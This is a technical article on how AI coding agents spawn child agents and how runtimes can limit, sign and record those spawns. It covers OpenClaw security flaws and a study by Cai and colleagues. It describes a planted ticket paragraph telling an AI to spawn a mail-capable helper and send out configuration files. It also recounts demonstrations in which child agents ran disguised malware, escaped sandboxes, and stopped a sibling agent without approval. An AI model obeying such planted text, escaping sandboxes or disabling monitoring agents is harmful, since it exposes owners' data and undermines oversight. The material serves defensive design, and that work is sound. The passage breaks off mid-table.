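# Spawn control for AI agents: how to govern, sign and record the creation of child agents

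## How one AI agent creates another, and what the new agent receives

Spawn control is the set of checks that a computer system applies when one AI agent creates another. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can call tools (a file editor, a web search, a mail client) and act on the results. In many current products, one of those tools starts another agent. Developers use it to split a large job into parts that run in parallel, or to keep a long search from filling the main agent's context window. The new agent reads files, changes code or sends messages with permissions it received from its creator.

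Older computer security practices are poorly suited to agents that create other agents. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) point out in *When Child Inherits* that network security developed around stable parties, namely human administrators and long-lived services that receive their credentials before they are deployed. Agents appear and disappear while the system is running, often at the request of other agents and with little human oversight of each creation.

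A running agent spawns another when it creates a new agent. The creator is the parent and the new agent is the child. The first agent, which a person or a service started, is the root.

### The agent and its runtime

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the runtime or, by some engineers, the harness, executes its tool calls, holds credentials and starts child agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this division of labour in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The runtime carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds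 of times, until the model returns a final message. The accumulated text is the agent's context, and the maximum length a model can handle is its context window.

The model can only output text that requests an action, such as opening a file or starting another agent, and the runtime controls whether that action happens. A safeguard in the runtime's code therefore applies whatever the model has read, provided that the agent cannot edit that code or its settings. If the safeguard is only in the model's instructions, it works only as long as the model follows them, and a sentence planted in a document may be enough to override it.

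### One spawn, step by step

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model spawns a child through an ordinary call to a tool named Agent, specifying the type of child and a prompt that describes the task. The runtime checks the call against its permission rules and limits, then opens a new model session with its own context window. It loads the child's system prompt (the standing instructions for that type of agent) and the parent's task prompt into that session, and the child starts its own loop of model and tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the child's intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside its session, and only its final message returns to the parent.

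The parent need not wait for that message. By default, Claude Code runs the child in the background. The tool call immediately returns a notice that the child has started, and the report arrives in a later turn. In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, the spawn tool also returns immediately, with an identifier for the run, and the child announces its result when it finishes, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*. When children create their own children, results pass up one level at a time, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, so the root receives an account that each level has rewritten along the way.

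Cai and colleagues give the same event a formal definition. Let A be the set of agents and E the set of parent-child links. An agent a that holds the capability "spawn" may create a new agent b, and the system changes as follows:

A ← A ∪ {b},  E ← E ∪ {(a, b)}

The child starts with a role, a set of capabilities, a memory mode and a lifespan (one task, or long-running). In this model, every child has exactly one parent, so the agents always form a tree with the main agent at its root. The definition does not tie the child's capabilities to the parent's, and the child's role alone determines which resources it may reach. A system that implements spawning therefore needs a separate rule for whether a parent may grant capabilities it does not have.

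### What passes to the child

The task text is the most visible thing a child agent receives. In Claude Code, it is the only content the parent itself gives an ordinary child, and Anthropic advises developers to include in it every file path, error message and earlier decision the child needs.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the runtime usually also gives an ordinary child the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state, and any skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) that the child's definition names. Anyone who can edit those files can therefore add text to the child's context without going through the parent. A definition can also give the child a memory directory that persists between conversations. A fork, which is a special kind of child, receives the whole conversation so far. Cai and colleagues distinguish three modes: the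 child inherits all of the parent's memory, a subset that the parent selects, or none. OpenClaw starts most children with a clean transcript and forks on request, but it forks by default when it binds a child to a chat thread.

Tools, by contrast, pass to the child by default. If a Claude Code child's definition lists no tools, the child receives the main conversation's tools, except for a few that the runtime withholds from children and others that it withholds from children running in the background. OpenClaw also gives a child every tool except those for managing sessions and the system, unless a stricter profile applies.

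Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to log in to services. OpenClaw looks up a child's credentials by the child's agent profile, then merges in a shared set as a fallback. It has no setting to isolate an agent from the shared set, so a child gets those logins even if its task needs none of them. In Claude Code, if a child's definition names an external tool server that the session already uses, the child shares the parent's connection to that server, and any login behind the connection also works for the child.

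A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Children in Codex inherit the parent's sandbox policy. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the runtime also reapplies the choices the user made during the session, even if the child's definition file sets different defaults. A user who loosened approvals for one command may therefore have loosened them for every later child. Similarly, when the main conversation in Claude Code runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, so does the child, whatever its definition specifies. In OpenClaw, a parent inside a sandbox cannot spawn a child outside one.

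A child agent can also receive a budget of money or time. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a spending cap on the combined costs of the parent and its children. Once the total reaches the cap, further spawns fail and the runtime stops any children still running in the background. There is no cap by default, so developers have to set one. OpenClaw lets the caller set a time limit in seconds for a single child.

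By default, an ordinary child agent in these products starts with little or none of the parent's conversation but most of the parent's tools, logins and permission settings. Leaving out the conversation saves tokens and keeps the child focused on its task, as the designers intended. For security, though, the arrangement is unbalanced, because the child can do nearly as much as the parent while knowing less about why it is acting.

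### A spawn and a message

A parent can also send new instructions to an existing child. In Claude Code, each call to the Agent tool creates a new instance, while the SendMessage tool continues an existing one with its full history and the same identifier. OpenClaw has one command to spawn a child and others to send text to a running one or steer it.

Spawning an agent adds it to the tree, and someone has to decide its identity and permissions. Messaging an agent adds text to one whose permissions are already in force. Checks that run only at creation do not cover these messages, so a child that passed every check can later receive very different orders. Anthropic limits the damage with two rules. A message from another agent does not count as the user's answer to a pending permission prompt, and it cannot change a child's permission settings.

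A message to a child agent that has finished its work can wake it again. In Claude Code, the woken child takes up a slot without passing the check on how many children may run at once.

### Some terms from computer security

The designs for controlling spawns come almost entirely from existing security practice. A resource is a service, file store or tool that accepts or refuses an agent's requests. A scope is a named permission that an agent holds and a resource enforces, such as repo:read for reading a code repository. Least privilege means that each party should hold only the scopes its task requires, so that a mistake or theft can do no more harm than those scopes allow.

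A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

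A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organization that the people relying on the certificate have already chosen to trust.

A bearer token is a string that gives access to whoever presents it, so anyone who steals it can use it. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a specification for networks of agents, defines an agent's credential as a short-lived bearer token that covers only a subset of what the agent may do.

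Expiry is the time after which a resource must refuse a token or certificate. It limits how long a stolen one remains useful, even if nobody notices the theft.

*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) applies signatures, certificates and expiry directly to spawning. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but it has no standing as a standard. In its example, a parent agent holds a certificate that lets it read and write data for 3,600 seconds. The child's certificate names the parent, permits only reading and lasts 900 seconds. A central authority issues both certificates, and the parent cannot issue one on its own.

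### A running example

Suppose a software team starts a root agent, R, to work through the week's customer tickets, fix the bugs they describe and mail the team a summary. R holds four scopes (repo:read, repo:write, tickets:read and mail:send) for 3,600 seconds. It spawns Reader to identify customers' complaints and locate the faults in the code, and Fixer to write the repairs. Reader finds more tickets than it can usefully hold in its context, so it spawns Summariser to condense them.

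| Agent | Parent | Depth | Scopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | none (the team started it) | 0 | repo:read, repo:write, tickets:read, mail:send |
| Reader | R | 1 | repo:read, tickets:read |
| Fixer | R | 1 | repo:read, repo:write |
| Summariser | Reader | 2 | tickets:read |

The team allows no agent deeper than depth 2 and no more than five children per agent at a time. Both limits are realistic, since OpenClaw's default is five children and OpenClaw has recommended depth 2 for most uses.

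Only R can send mail, and Reader can change nothing at all. On paper the division of scopes is a good one.

Reader then opens a ticket that an outsider filed through the public support form. The ticket contains an ordinary complaint about a login page, followed by a paragraph addressed to any AI that reads it. The paragraph instructs the AI to create a helper with permission to send mail, and to have the helper send the repository's configuration files to an address outside the company. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material an agent reads as an instruction. If Reader's model complies, it can proceed even without mail:send. It can request a new child that holds the scope, or copy the paragraph into an order to Summariser or into its report to R, which does hold the scope. Cai and colleagues have built working exploits in which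 the compromise of one agent spreads to others in the same tree.

Take the request for a new child. Before the runtime acts on it, somebody must have decided how the system answers five questions.

- May this child exist? Reader sits at depth 1 and has one child, so the team's two limits would let a second one through.
- Who made it? The mail service, when the helper calls, needs some way to tell that Reader created it, and that R did not.
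- What may it do? The request names mail:send, which Reader does not hold, although the root of the same tree does.
- How can the team stop it? Shutting down Reader achieves little if the helper carries on with a token of its own.
- What record remains? A week later an investigator will want to know which agent requested the helper, with which scopes and on whose authority, and the agents concerned will have ceased to exist.

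## How a compromise passes from parent to child

An attacker who gets one agent to read a malicious paragraph may gain control of several, because that agent passes text, tools and logins to the children it creates. Cai and colleagues assume one agent in the tree already follows the attacker's instructions, and ask how far the harm can spread from there. In their model, the attacker can only put text where some agent will read it, and cannot touch the host machine, the operating system or the agents' configuration. The user gives the agents honest tasks and checks the final answer, but cannot inspect every intermediate result.

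### Three rules for a tree of agents

In the formal model, each spawn adds one agent and one parent-child link to a tree. A session-based child keeps a conversation open over many turns, often with a person in its own chat thread. A task-oriented child receives one job, returns the result and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent with the "kill" capability may stop certain other agents.

On top of the tree, Cai and colleagues set three invariants, which are conditions that a correct runtime keeps true whatever the agents do. Termination scope governs who may stop whom:

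Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀)

Here κ(a) is the set of capabilities that agent a holds, E is the set of parent-child links and a₀ is the root. An agent with "kill" may stop its own child, and the root may stop any agent. In the ticket-handling team, Reader may stop Summariser but not Fixer. The paper's explanation of the formula is looser, since it lets a parent stop any of its descendants. Under the formula, an agent at depth 1 cannot stop its grandchild, so a builder who allows depth 3 has to choose between the two readings.

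Under memory isolation, a child must hold no more of its parent's memory than its inheritance mode allows, which may be all of it, a selected part or none.

Resource access ties a child's tools to its role:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

where ρ(b) is the role of child b and τ gives the resources authorized for that role. Like the definition of a spawn, this condition leaves the parent's own permissions out. If the team's system includes a "mailer" role, Reader could create a helper with mail:send and break none of the three invariants. The capability registry that the authors propose adds the missing rule, under which a parent cannot grant what it does not hold.

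### Four demonstrations on OpenClaw

The paper tests these conditions on what it calls OpenClaw "Version 3.13", presumably release 2026.3.13. The researchers ran it in an isolated container and exchanged messages with the agents on a private Discord chat server. The paper describes the installation as stock, but the researchers had changed one important setting by turning on command-line access.

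To test memory isolation, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain shared file whenever a message contained a keyword. They then had it spawn a child to tell jokes about history, and gave the child no instruction about the keyword or the file. After changing the file's contents, they sent the child a message containing the keyword. The child read the file and reported the new contents. The rule in this test was harmless, but a malicious one could pass to a child the same way. If every spawn copies the parent's full memory, a single injection into the root's context reaches every descendant. The researchers present this as a worst case, because a task-oriented child is unaffected if the prompt it receives leaves out the poisoned part.

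They also claim that OpenClaw copies the parent's full context whatever memory mode the developer intended. That is too broad, at least for later versions. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, only children bound to a chat thread copy the parent's conversation by default. The joke-telling child ran as a session on Discord, which suggests that it was thread-bound. The keyword rule may also have reached the child through a file. Even a child that doesn't copy the conversation loads two of the workspace's instruction files, and the main agent could have saved the rule in one of them. The demonstration does not show which route the rule took, and a defence that only blocks copied conversations would leave the files open.

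To test resource access, the researchers planted a malicious program disguised as an audio file. They spawned a child whose opening prompt had nothing to do with running commands, then instructed it to make the file executable, run it and register it to start at every login. The child did all of this, and the program ran again after a reboot. OpenClaw did not block any step or ask the user to confirm one. The child had command-line access even though its task never called for it. The researchers had turned that access on themselves, but they point out that owners who want a capable agent often have to do the same.

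Another weakness is that a parent and child run at the same time, but nothing synchronizes their memories after the spawn. In the demonstration, the main agent read a shared file that was marked safe and recorded a verdict of "safe". Meanwhile, a child overwrote the file to mark it compromised. The verdict stood, and OpenClaw notified neither agent of what the other had done. Programmers have long known about this race between checking something and relying on the check, and it can affect any two programs that share a file.

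The paper also derives a case more specific to spawning, though it does not stage it. A parent picks up a malicious instruction and spawns a child that copies it. If someone then notices the instruction and removes it from the parent, the child still has its copy and may keep acting on it. A user's correction can fail in the same way. If the child has already started when the user tells the parent to leave a database alone, the child continues under its original instructions.

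In the last demonstration, the main agent had two children. One reported the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes, and the other updated the price every 10 seconds for an hour. The authors told the first child in plain language to stop the second, and it did so without the parent's approval. An attacker could remove a child that monitors or verifies the others' work in the same way. The authors concede that an owner would probably notice that a task had stopped.

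It is unclear how the reporter stopped its sibling. The paper attributes the stop to the agent's reasoning and not to a discrete tool call, but some software must have ended the sibling's run. OpenClaw had patched a closely related flaw in release 2026.3.11, shortly before the release the paper appears to have tested. According to OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, a sandboxed child at the bottom of the tree could stop or redirect a sibling because OpenClaw checked the request against the parent's authority instead of the child's. A redirected sibling kept its own broader tools, so the sandboxed child could act through them. The fix took the control tool away from children at the bottom of the tree and limited other agents to controlling their own descendants. Perhaps that fix missed a route, or perhaps the reporter went around the control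 tool, for instance through the command line, and each problem would need a different repair.

In theory the four weaknesses reinforce each other. Copied memory carries the attacker's instruction into a child, and surplus tools let the child act on it. The copy remains after someone cleans up the parent, and the child can stop a sibling that was supposed to catch it. But Cai and colleagues exploited each weakness separately and report no run of the whole sequence. They also entered the decisive instructions directly in the agents' own sessions. That fits their assumption that one agent is already compromised, but it doesn't show how often text hidden in a ticket or a web page would have the same effect.

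### Other models and other frameworks

The paper reports that the attacks' core behaviours were also reproduced with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. It concludes that changing the model gives no meaningful protection because the weaknesses lie in the framework.

The evidence doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. A runtime that gives every child a command line does so with any model, but the model still affects whether the child misuses it. The program in the paper was disguised as an audio file to get around a vendor's safeguards, so a plainer request would apparently have met more resistance. The paper also gives no success rates or number of attempts, so its results don't distinguish a model that complied every time from one that complied once in twenty.

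Cai and colleagues compared OpenClaw with two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes. Both create only task-oriented children, so the attack in which a session-based child stops its sibling does not apply. Each child starts from a prompt written for its role, not the parent's whole conversation, so an injection spreads only if the parent includes the poisoned text. The timing weakness remains, because a correction to the parent does not reach a child that is already running. Neither framework restricts tools by role when a child calls them, although both give children fewer tools than OpenClaw does. Hermes also asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to the user and mainly protects the operating system, leaving the files in the agent's workspace exposed.

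According to the paper, Agent Zero and Hermes do better because they have fewer features, and neither has a deliberate security design. Either framework may acquire the matching weakness if it later adds children that hold long conversations. This comparison is based on how the frameworks are built, since the paper reports no demonstrations on them.

The evidence for the proposed defences is weaker than the evidence for the attacks. After each demonstration, the paper explains how one of its mechanisms would have blocked the attack: the capability registry, a filter on the memory a child inherits, or a shared log of later changes. It does not report building any of these or rerunning the attacks with one in place. The memory filter depends on correct labels for each piece of the parent's memory, and the paper leaves the labelling to future work.

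### Spawn failures that OpenClaw has fixed

OpenClaw's security advisories are firmer evidence that runtimes have spawning defects, because each one covers a specific defect that was fixed in a named release. A defect usually receives a CVE number from an international catalogue, a GHSA number from the code-hosting site GitHub, or both. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. None of the records below describes an attack on a real user.

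An OpenClaw installation can contain several configured agents, some sandboxed and some not, and the owner can allow one to spawn a child under another's configuration. The flaw CVE-2026-32048 let a sandboxed parent pick a configuration with the sandbox turned off. The child then ran unconfined, and the parent could ask it to do what the sandbox had forbidden. OpenClaw has rejected such spawns since release 2026.3.1, according to GCVE's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026), a public database's copy of GitHub's advisory.

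GitHub rated this flaw Moderate, but OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) lists a score of 7.7, or High, from the security firm VulnCheck. The ratings differ because GitHub assumed a small loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, while VulnCheck assumed a severe loss of both. The harm an escaped child can do depends on what it finds outside the sandbox, which varies by owner.

The repair covered only one way of spawning. OpenClaw can also start an external coding agent, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, through its ACP mode. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25423 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) attributes the resulting flaw, GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3, to a missing check. The ordinary mode checked that a sandboxed parent's child was also sandboxed, but the ACP mode did not, so a sandboxed parent could start a session on the host machine. GitLab's advisory database entry, *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026),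 scores the flaw at 8.0. OpenClaw now refuses every ACP spawn from a sandboxed parent.

That second repair did not cover a chat command, /acp spawn. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026) explains that the command started the ACP session directly, without first applying the guard that OpenClaw had just added to the tool. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw's ACP child sessions inherit subagent security envelope constraints*, a restricted child could also start an ACP child that did not inherit the limits on depth, on the number of children, or on which agents it could control or target. A team that relied on a depth limit to contain its tree of agents could have lost that protection without changing any setting.

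These flaws all arose because OpenClaw's developers attached each check to a particular way of spawning, which left the other ways unchecked until somebody found them. An auditor should list every path in the code that can create an agent and confirm that each one goes through the same checks.

Two more flaws concern what a child could see after it started. OpenClaw's session_status tool, which reports on a running session, accepted any session's identifier. According to GCVE's *GHSA-WCXR-59V9-RXR8* (2026), a sandboxed child could use it to read the data of its parent or a sibling, and to change which model the other session ran on. Changing the model could be as serious as reading the data, since a child could move its parent to a model that is easier to deceive. The fix made the tool enforce the sandbox boundary before reading or changing anything. By July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation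 listed session_status among the tools withheld from all children.

The other flaw was minor. When a sandboxed parent spawned a child, OpenClaw could put the workspace's real path on the host machine into the child's prompt. OSV's *CVE-2026-53826* (2026) adds that related memory context could leak as well. The path gives no access by itself, but a compromised child that escaped the sandbox could use it to find the workspace. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026) notes that the advisory does not change OpenClaw's wider assumptions, so installed plugins and logged-in operators still count as trusted.

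The table lists all seven flaws in the order of the releases that fixed them. The higher score for CVE-2026-32918 comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026).

| Flaw | What went wrong | Affected releases | Fixed in | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-32048 | Sandboxed parent, unsandboxed child | Up to 2026.2.26 | 2026.3.1 | Moderate in GCVE, 7.7 (High) in OSV |
| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3 | ACP spawn skipped the sandbox check | Up to 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.2 | 8.0 (High) in GitLab |
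| CVE-2026-27646 | Chat command skipped the same check | Before 2026.3.7 | 2026.3.7 | 6.1 (Medium) in GitLab |
| GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff | Child could stop or redirect a sibling | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | 8.8 (High) in OSV |
| CVE-2026-32918 | Child could read or alter other sessions | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | High in GCVE, 9.2 (Critical) in OSV |
| CVE-2026-44997 | ACP child escaped depth and number limits | Up to 2026.4.21 | 2026.4.22 | No score in Corgea |
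| CVE-2026-53826 | Host path leaked into the child's prompt | Before 2026.4.26 | 2026.4.26 | 2.3 (Low) in OSV, 4.3 (Medium) in GitLab |

If Cai and colleagues did test release 2026.3.13, their installation already had the first five of these fixes. The child with needless command-line access still succeeded because OpenClaw gives children most of its tools by design. Patches restore the limits that the developers intended, but an owner who wants tighter limits than the defaults has to configure them.

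### From one agent to a whole tree

Larger trees give an attacker more agents to aim at. With OpenClaw's default limit of five active children per agent, a full tree has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents at depth 2, and 31 + 125 = 156 at depth 3. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given agent during a job, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least one agent out of n is then

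P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 31 agents, 0.99³¹ is about 0.73, so the chance is 27%. For 156 agents, it is 79%. OpenClaw's default depth of 1 allows only six agents, so the chance is about 6%.

The 1% figure is an illustrative assumption, and the true figure would vary with the model, the task and the attacker. The tree sizes are also approximate. By default, OpenClaw runs only eight children at a time across the whole installation, so the agents in a full tree of 156 would not all work at once. But the limit of five counts only active children, so a parent can replace those that finish, and a long job may create more than 156 agents.

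The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that agents are compromised independently, since agents in one tree share much of what they read. Suppose that every agent loads the same project instruction file, that this file is the only danger, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of altering it. Each agent's own risk is still 1%, and the average number of compromised agents in the larger tree is still 1.56. But the chance that any agent is compromised falls from 79% to 1%, and when it happens the attacker gets all 156 agents together. Because compromise is so rare in this case, an owner learns very little about the next job from fifty jobs without trouble.

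Inherited context links the agents in a different way. Suppose that each agent again faces its own 1% risk from the material it reads, and that each child copies whatever its parent had picked up before the spawn. A child is then clean only if every agent on the line from the root down to it stayed clean. For an agent at depth d, the risk becomes

1 − 0.99^(d+1)

which is 1% for the root, about 2% at depth 1, 3% at depth 2 and 4% at depth 3. If compromises always come before the spawns, the chance that at least one agent falls is still 79% in the larger tree, because the attacker must still reach some agent directly. But the average number of compromised agents rises from 1.56 to about 5.8. In the tree of 31, it rises from 0.31 to about 0.85. A compromise at the bottom of the tree affects one agent, while a compromise at the root affects them all.

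The number of compromised agents is a poor measure of harm, because agents differ in what they can do. In the simple case with independent risks, if only the root holds the mail:send permission, the attacker has a 1% chance of directly compromising an agent that can send mail, however large the tree grows. If every child also receives the permission, the chance is 27% with 31 agents and 79% with 156. OpenClaw's handling of credentials resembles the second case, since children can always fall back on the main agent's logins.

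In the ticket-handling team, a compromised Summariser could not change the code or send mail, but the attacker's request could still reach R through the children's reports. Restricting mail:send to the root keeps the risk near 1% only if R does not follow instructions in those reports.

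## Deciding whether an agent may spawn, and how many children it may have

Most agents never need to spawn a child. In the ticket-handling team, Fixer can repair code and Summariser can condense text on their own. If the runtime gives them a spawn tool anyway, an attacker who takes over either agent can use it. A builder should treat spawning as a separate permission, withhold it by default, and grant it only to agents whose job involves delegation (here R and Reader).

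Current products follow this rule to different degrees. In OpenClaw, the main agent can spawn under the standard coding profile, but its children cannot unless the owner raises the depth limit. In Claude Code, a child above the lowest permitted layer receives the spawn tool unless its definition omits the tool. In the agent builder from the database company ClickHouse, developers turn spawning on for each parent and pick the children it may use. A separate switch lets an agent spawn copies of itself.

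Permission to spawn should also specify which types of children the agent may create. Claude Code lets a team list the permitted types in an agent's definition, but according to Anthropic the list only applies when the agent runs as the main conversation. The runtime ignores the list in a child's definition. If Reader is a child and its definition permits only Summariser, Reader could still spawn a Fixer and might change code through it. A deny rule in the settings can block a type of child, but it applies to the whole session, including R.

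*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built at Amazon in which the right to spawn has three levels: off, drive and persist. At the drive level, a parent may start children, but the runtime retires each one as soon as the call that started it returns. At the persist level, children may outlive the call. Drive would suit Reader, because Summariser would be retired after returning its text, leaving no idle child for anyone to message later.

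### Five checks before a child exists

Version 03 of Trujillo's Internet-Draft, from September 2026, sets out a full admission sequence, which is run by a trusted service called the registry. Every agent has its own template, an approved description that lists its identifier, the scopes it may hold, the children it may spawn and how many of those children may exist at once. The agent's certificate contains a copy of the template.

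To request a child, the parent sends the registry the child's identifier, the scopes it wants for the child, a timestamp and a random number. The registry rejects any request whose timestamp is more than 60 seconds from its own clock, or whose random number it has already received, so an eavesdropper cannot resend an old request. It then checks five things in order.

1. Listed child: the parent's certificate must include the spawn operation and name the requested child.
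2. Registered template: the registry must hold a signed template for the child that nobody has revoked or disabled. The template must belong to the parent's organization, or to one that has granted that organization access.
3. Current policy: the parent's policy must name the child. A policy is a signed document that the template's owner can change without replacing the certificate.
4. Scope subset: the parent must itself hold every scope it requests for the child.
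5. Child count: the parent must have fewer live children than its maximum, and the requested child must not already hold a live certificate.

Any failed check ends the request. If all five pass, the registry issues the child's certificate. An agent with no policy in force cannot spawn, even if its certificate lists children.

Suppose Reader follows the malicious ticket and asks for a helper that can send mail. The request fails the listed-child check because Reader's certificate names only Summariser. If the attacker has Reader ask for Summariser with mail:send instead, the request fails the scope check. A request for a second Summariser with only tickets:read fails the count check because Summariser is already live. The registry can refuse all three requests without recognizing the ticket as malicious.

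The registry would, however, approve a request for a listed child with ordinary scopes. The attacker could wait for Summariser to finish and have Reader spawn it again with a poisoned task. The request does not contain the task text, so the registry cannot inspect it.

Trujillo also requires the registry to refuse a spawn request whenever it cannot complete a check, for instance because the policy store is unreachable, and forbids any fallback mode. Under this design, a registry outage stops all spawning.

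### A signed list and a live lookup

The registry reads the permitted children and the parent's scopes from the parent's certificate, and it consults current records for the template, the policy and the count. Trujillo requires both sources because each makes up for a weakness in the other.

A certificate records only what was permitted when it was issued. Suppose Reader receives one at 10:00, valid for an hour, and at 10:05 the team discovers a dangerous fault in Summariser's template and revokes the template. Reader's certificate still names Summariser, so a registry that relied on the certificate alone could go on creating faulty Summarisers for another 55 minutes. Trujillo recommends that certificates last no more than one day but allows up to seven, so the gap could be much longer.

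A live lookup can confirm that a template is sound, but not that the requester may use it. Trujillo points out that without the certificate, any party could forge a request for any template. The certificate ties the request to a specific agent and sets the outer limit of what that agent may spawn.

The owner can remove Summariser from Reader's policy at short notice, but cannot add a child that Reader's certificate does not name. A mistaken policy change can therefore only restore children that somebody had already approved. For this to work, the registry has to fetch the policy itself and ignore any copy that the agent supplies.

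### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose R is allowed five children and already has four. It requests two more at the same moment, which is normal for a model that splits a job into parallel parts. One process in the registry reads the count as four. Before it records the new child, a second process also reads the count as four. Both approve a child, and R ends up with six. With ten simultaneous requests, it could end up with fourteen.

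Trujillo's remedy is for the registry to compare the count with the limit and record the new child in one atomic, or indivisible, step. The second request then has to wait, and it fails because five children are already recorded. A database transaction or a lock can provide this. If the registry runs on several servers, they must share one count. A resource cannot enforce the limit in the registry's place, because it can count only the children named in the documents that agents present to it.

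The software also needs a rule for when a child stops counting toward its parent's limit. A run with no recorded end may have crashed, so OpenClaw drops unfinished runs from its count after a certain time. But OpenClaw sets no time limit on a child by default, so a child could still be working when it is dropped from the count. The parent could then exceed its limit.

A registry can avoid this by counting only certificates that have neither expired nor been revoked, so a child leaves the count when its authority ends. However, a child that finishes in one minute but has a fifteen-minute certificate occupies a place for another fourteen minutes. Trujillo requires automatic revocation when a task is complete, which would free the place sooner.

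His accounting is also strict in that each template describes exactly one agent. A team that wants five identical Summarisers at once must register five templates, and both the owner and a second party, the policy authority, must sign each one. The number of live agents can therefore never exceed the number of templates. This limit is reassuring for a small, stable team of agents but awkward for bulk work. For example, Codex has an experimental tool that reads a spreadsheet and starts one worker for each row.

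### Depth, breadth, concurrency and total

Builders can limit a tree of agents in four ways. A depth limit sets how many layers may exist below the root, and a per-parent limit sets how many children each agent may have. A concurrency limit sets how many agents may run at the same time in a session or installation. A total limit counts every agent created during a job, including those that have finished.

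Depth and breadth together determine the size of a full tree. If every agent above the bottom layer has b children and the bottom layer is at depth d, the layer at depth k contains bᵏ agents. For b greater than 1, the whole tree contains

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

| Children per parent (b) | Depth (d) | Calculation | Agents in a full tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | (125 − 1)/4 | 31 |
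| 5 | 3 | (625 − 1)/4 | 156 |
| 10 | 5 | (1,000,000 − 1)/9 | 111,111 |

Most of the agents are in the bottom layer (125 of the 156, and 100,000 of the 111,111), so lowering the depth limit is usually the quickest way to shrink a tree. Removing one layer from the tree of 156 leaves 31 agents, a cut of 80%, while reducing the children per parent from five to four leaves 85, a cut of 46%. At the highest values OpenClaw accepts, 20 children per parent and depth 5, the formula gives 3,368,421 agents.

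The formula describes a tree at one moment. Because new children can replace finished ones, a compromised parent limited to 20 children at once could create 1,200 in an hour if each lasted a minute. Claude Code doesn't limit how many agents a session can create in total. In Codex's spreadsheet tool, the number of rows sets the total, so if the rows are customers' tickets, outsiders can decide how many agents the team pays for.

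Trujillo's template has no field for depth, so the lists of permitted children determine it. R's certificate lists Reader as a permitted child, Reader's lists Summariser, and Summariser's lists none. An auditor has to follow these lists to find the maximum depth. A single depth limit in the runtime is easier to check, as long as the runtime reliably keeps track of where each child is in the tree. OpenClaw writes each child's role into its session record when the child is spawned, so that a session restored after a restart does not accidentally regain the power to spawn.

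### Copying a budget and lending it

Even a small tree can be expensive if each agent works for a long time, so it also needs a spending limit. How a child receives its budget makes a large difference.

Suppose R has a budget of 100 units and starts ten children. If the runtime copies R's cap to each child, the eleven agents may spend 1,100 units in total. If each child starts ten more agents and the runtime copies the cap again, the 111 agents may spend 11,100 units. Checking any single agent would not reveal the problem, because no agent has exceeded its own cap.

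L3M avoids this by making a parent lend each child part of its own budget when it spawns. The budget is called fuel, and one unit allows one call to the model. The runtime refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. R could lend 8 units to each of ten children and keep 20. A child with 8 units can lend at most 8 to its own children, so the whole tree still has 100, however deep it grows. If R tried to lend 12 units to each child, the first eight loans would use 96 and the runtime would refuse the ninth.

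When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent. To keep the total at 100 over a long job, the runtime must subtract what the child spent from the returned loan. Otherwise R could lend the same 8 units repeatedly. Eisenach and colleagues proved their bound for one batch of loans and acknowledge that later loans and returns need a further argument. Fuel is only a rough measure of money spent, because a call with a nearly full context window generally costs more than a short one.

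A shared pool also keeps the total fixed. The spending cap described earlier, in Anthropic's Agent SDK (a toolkit for building applications on Claude Code), works this way. No child holds units it does not need, but one runaway child can use up the whole pool and stop its siblings' work. Under lending, a runaway Summariser with 8 units can waste only those 8.

According to Anthropic, a query that reaches the SDK's spending cap can end at or above it, so a developer should leave a margin. The cap also applies to each SDK call separately, so a program that makes ten calls, each with a cap of $5, could spend about $50 unless it keeps its own running total.

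### Limits in current products

The table shows the limits that OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenClaw and ClickHouse document. The figures for Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw are defaults that owners can change. A dash means the product's documentation on child agents gives no such limit.

| Product | Depth | Children per parent | Running at once | Total created | Money or time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
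| Codex | 1 | – | 6 open agent threads | – | 1,800 seconds per worker in spreadsheet jobs |
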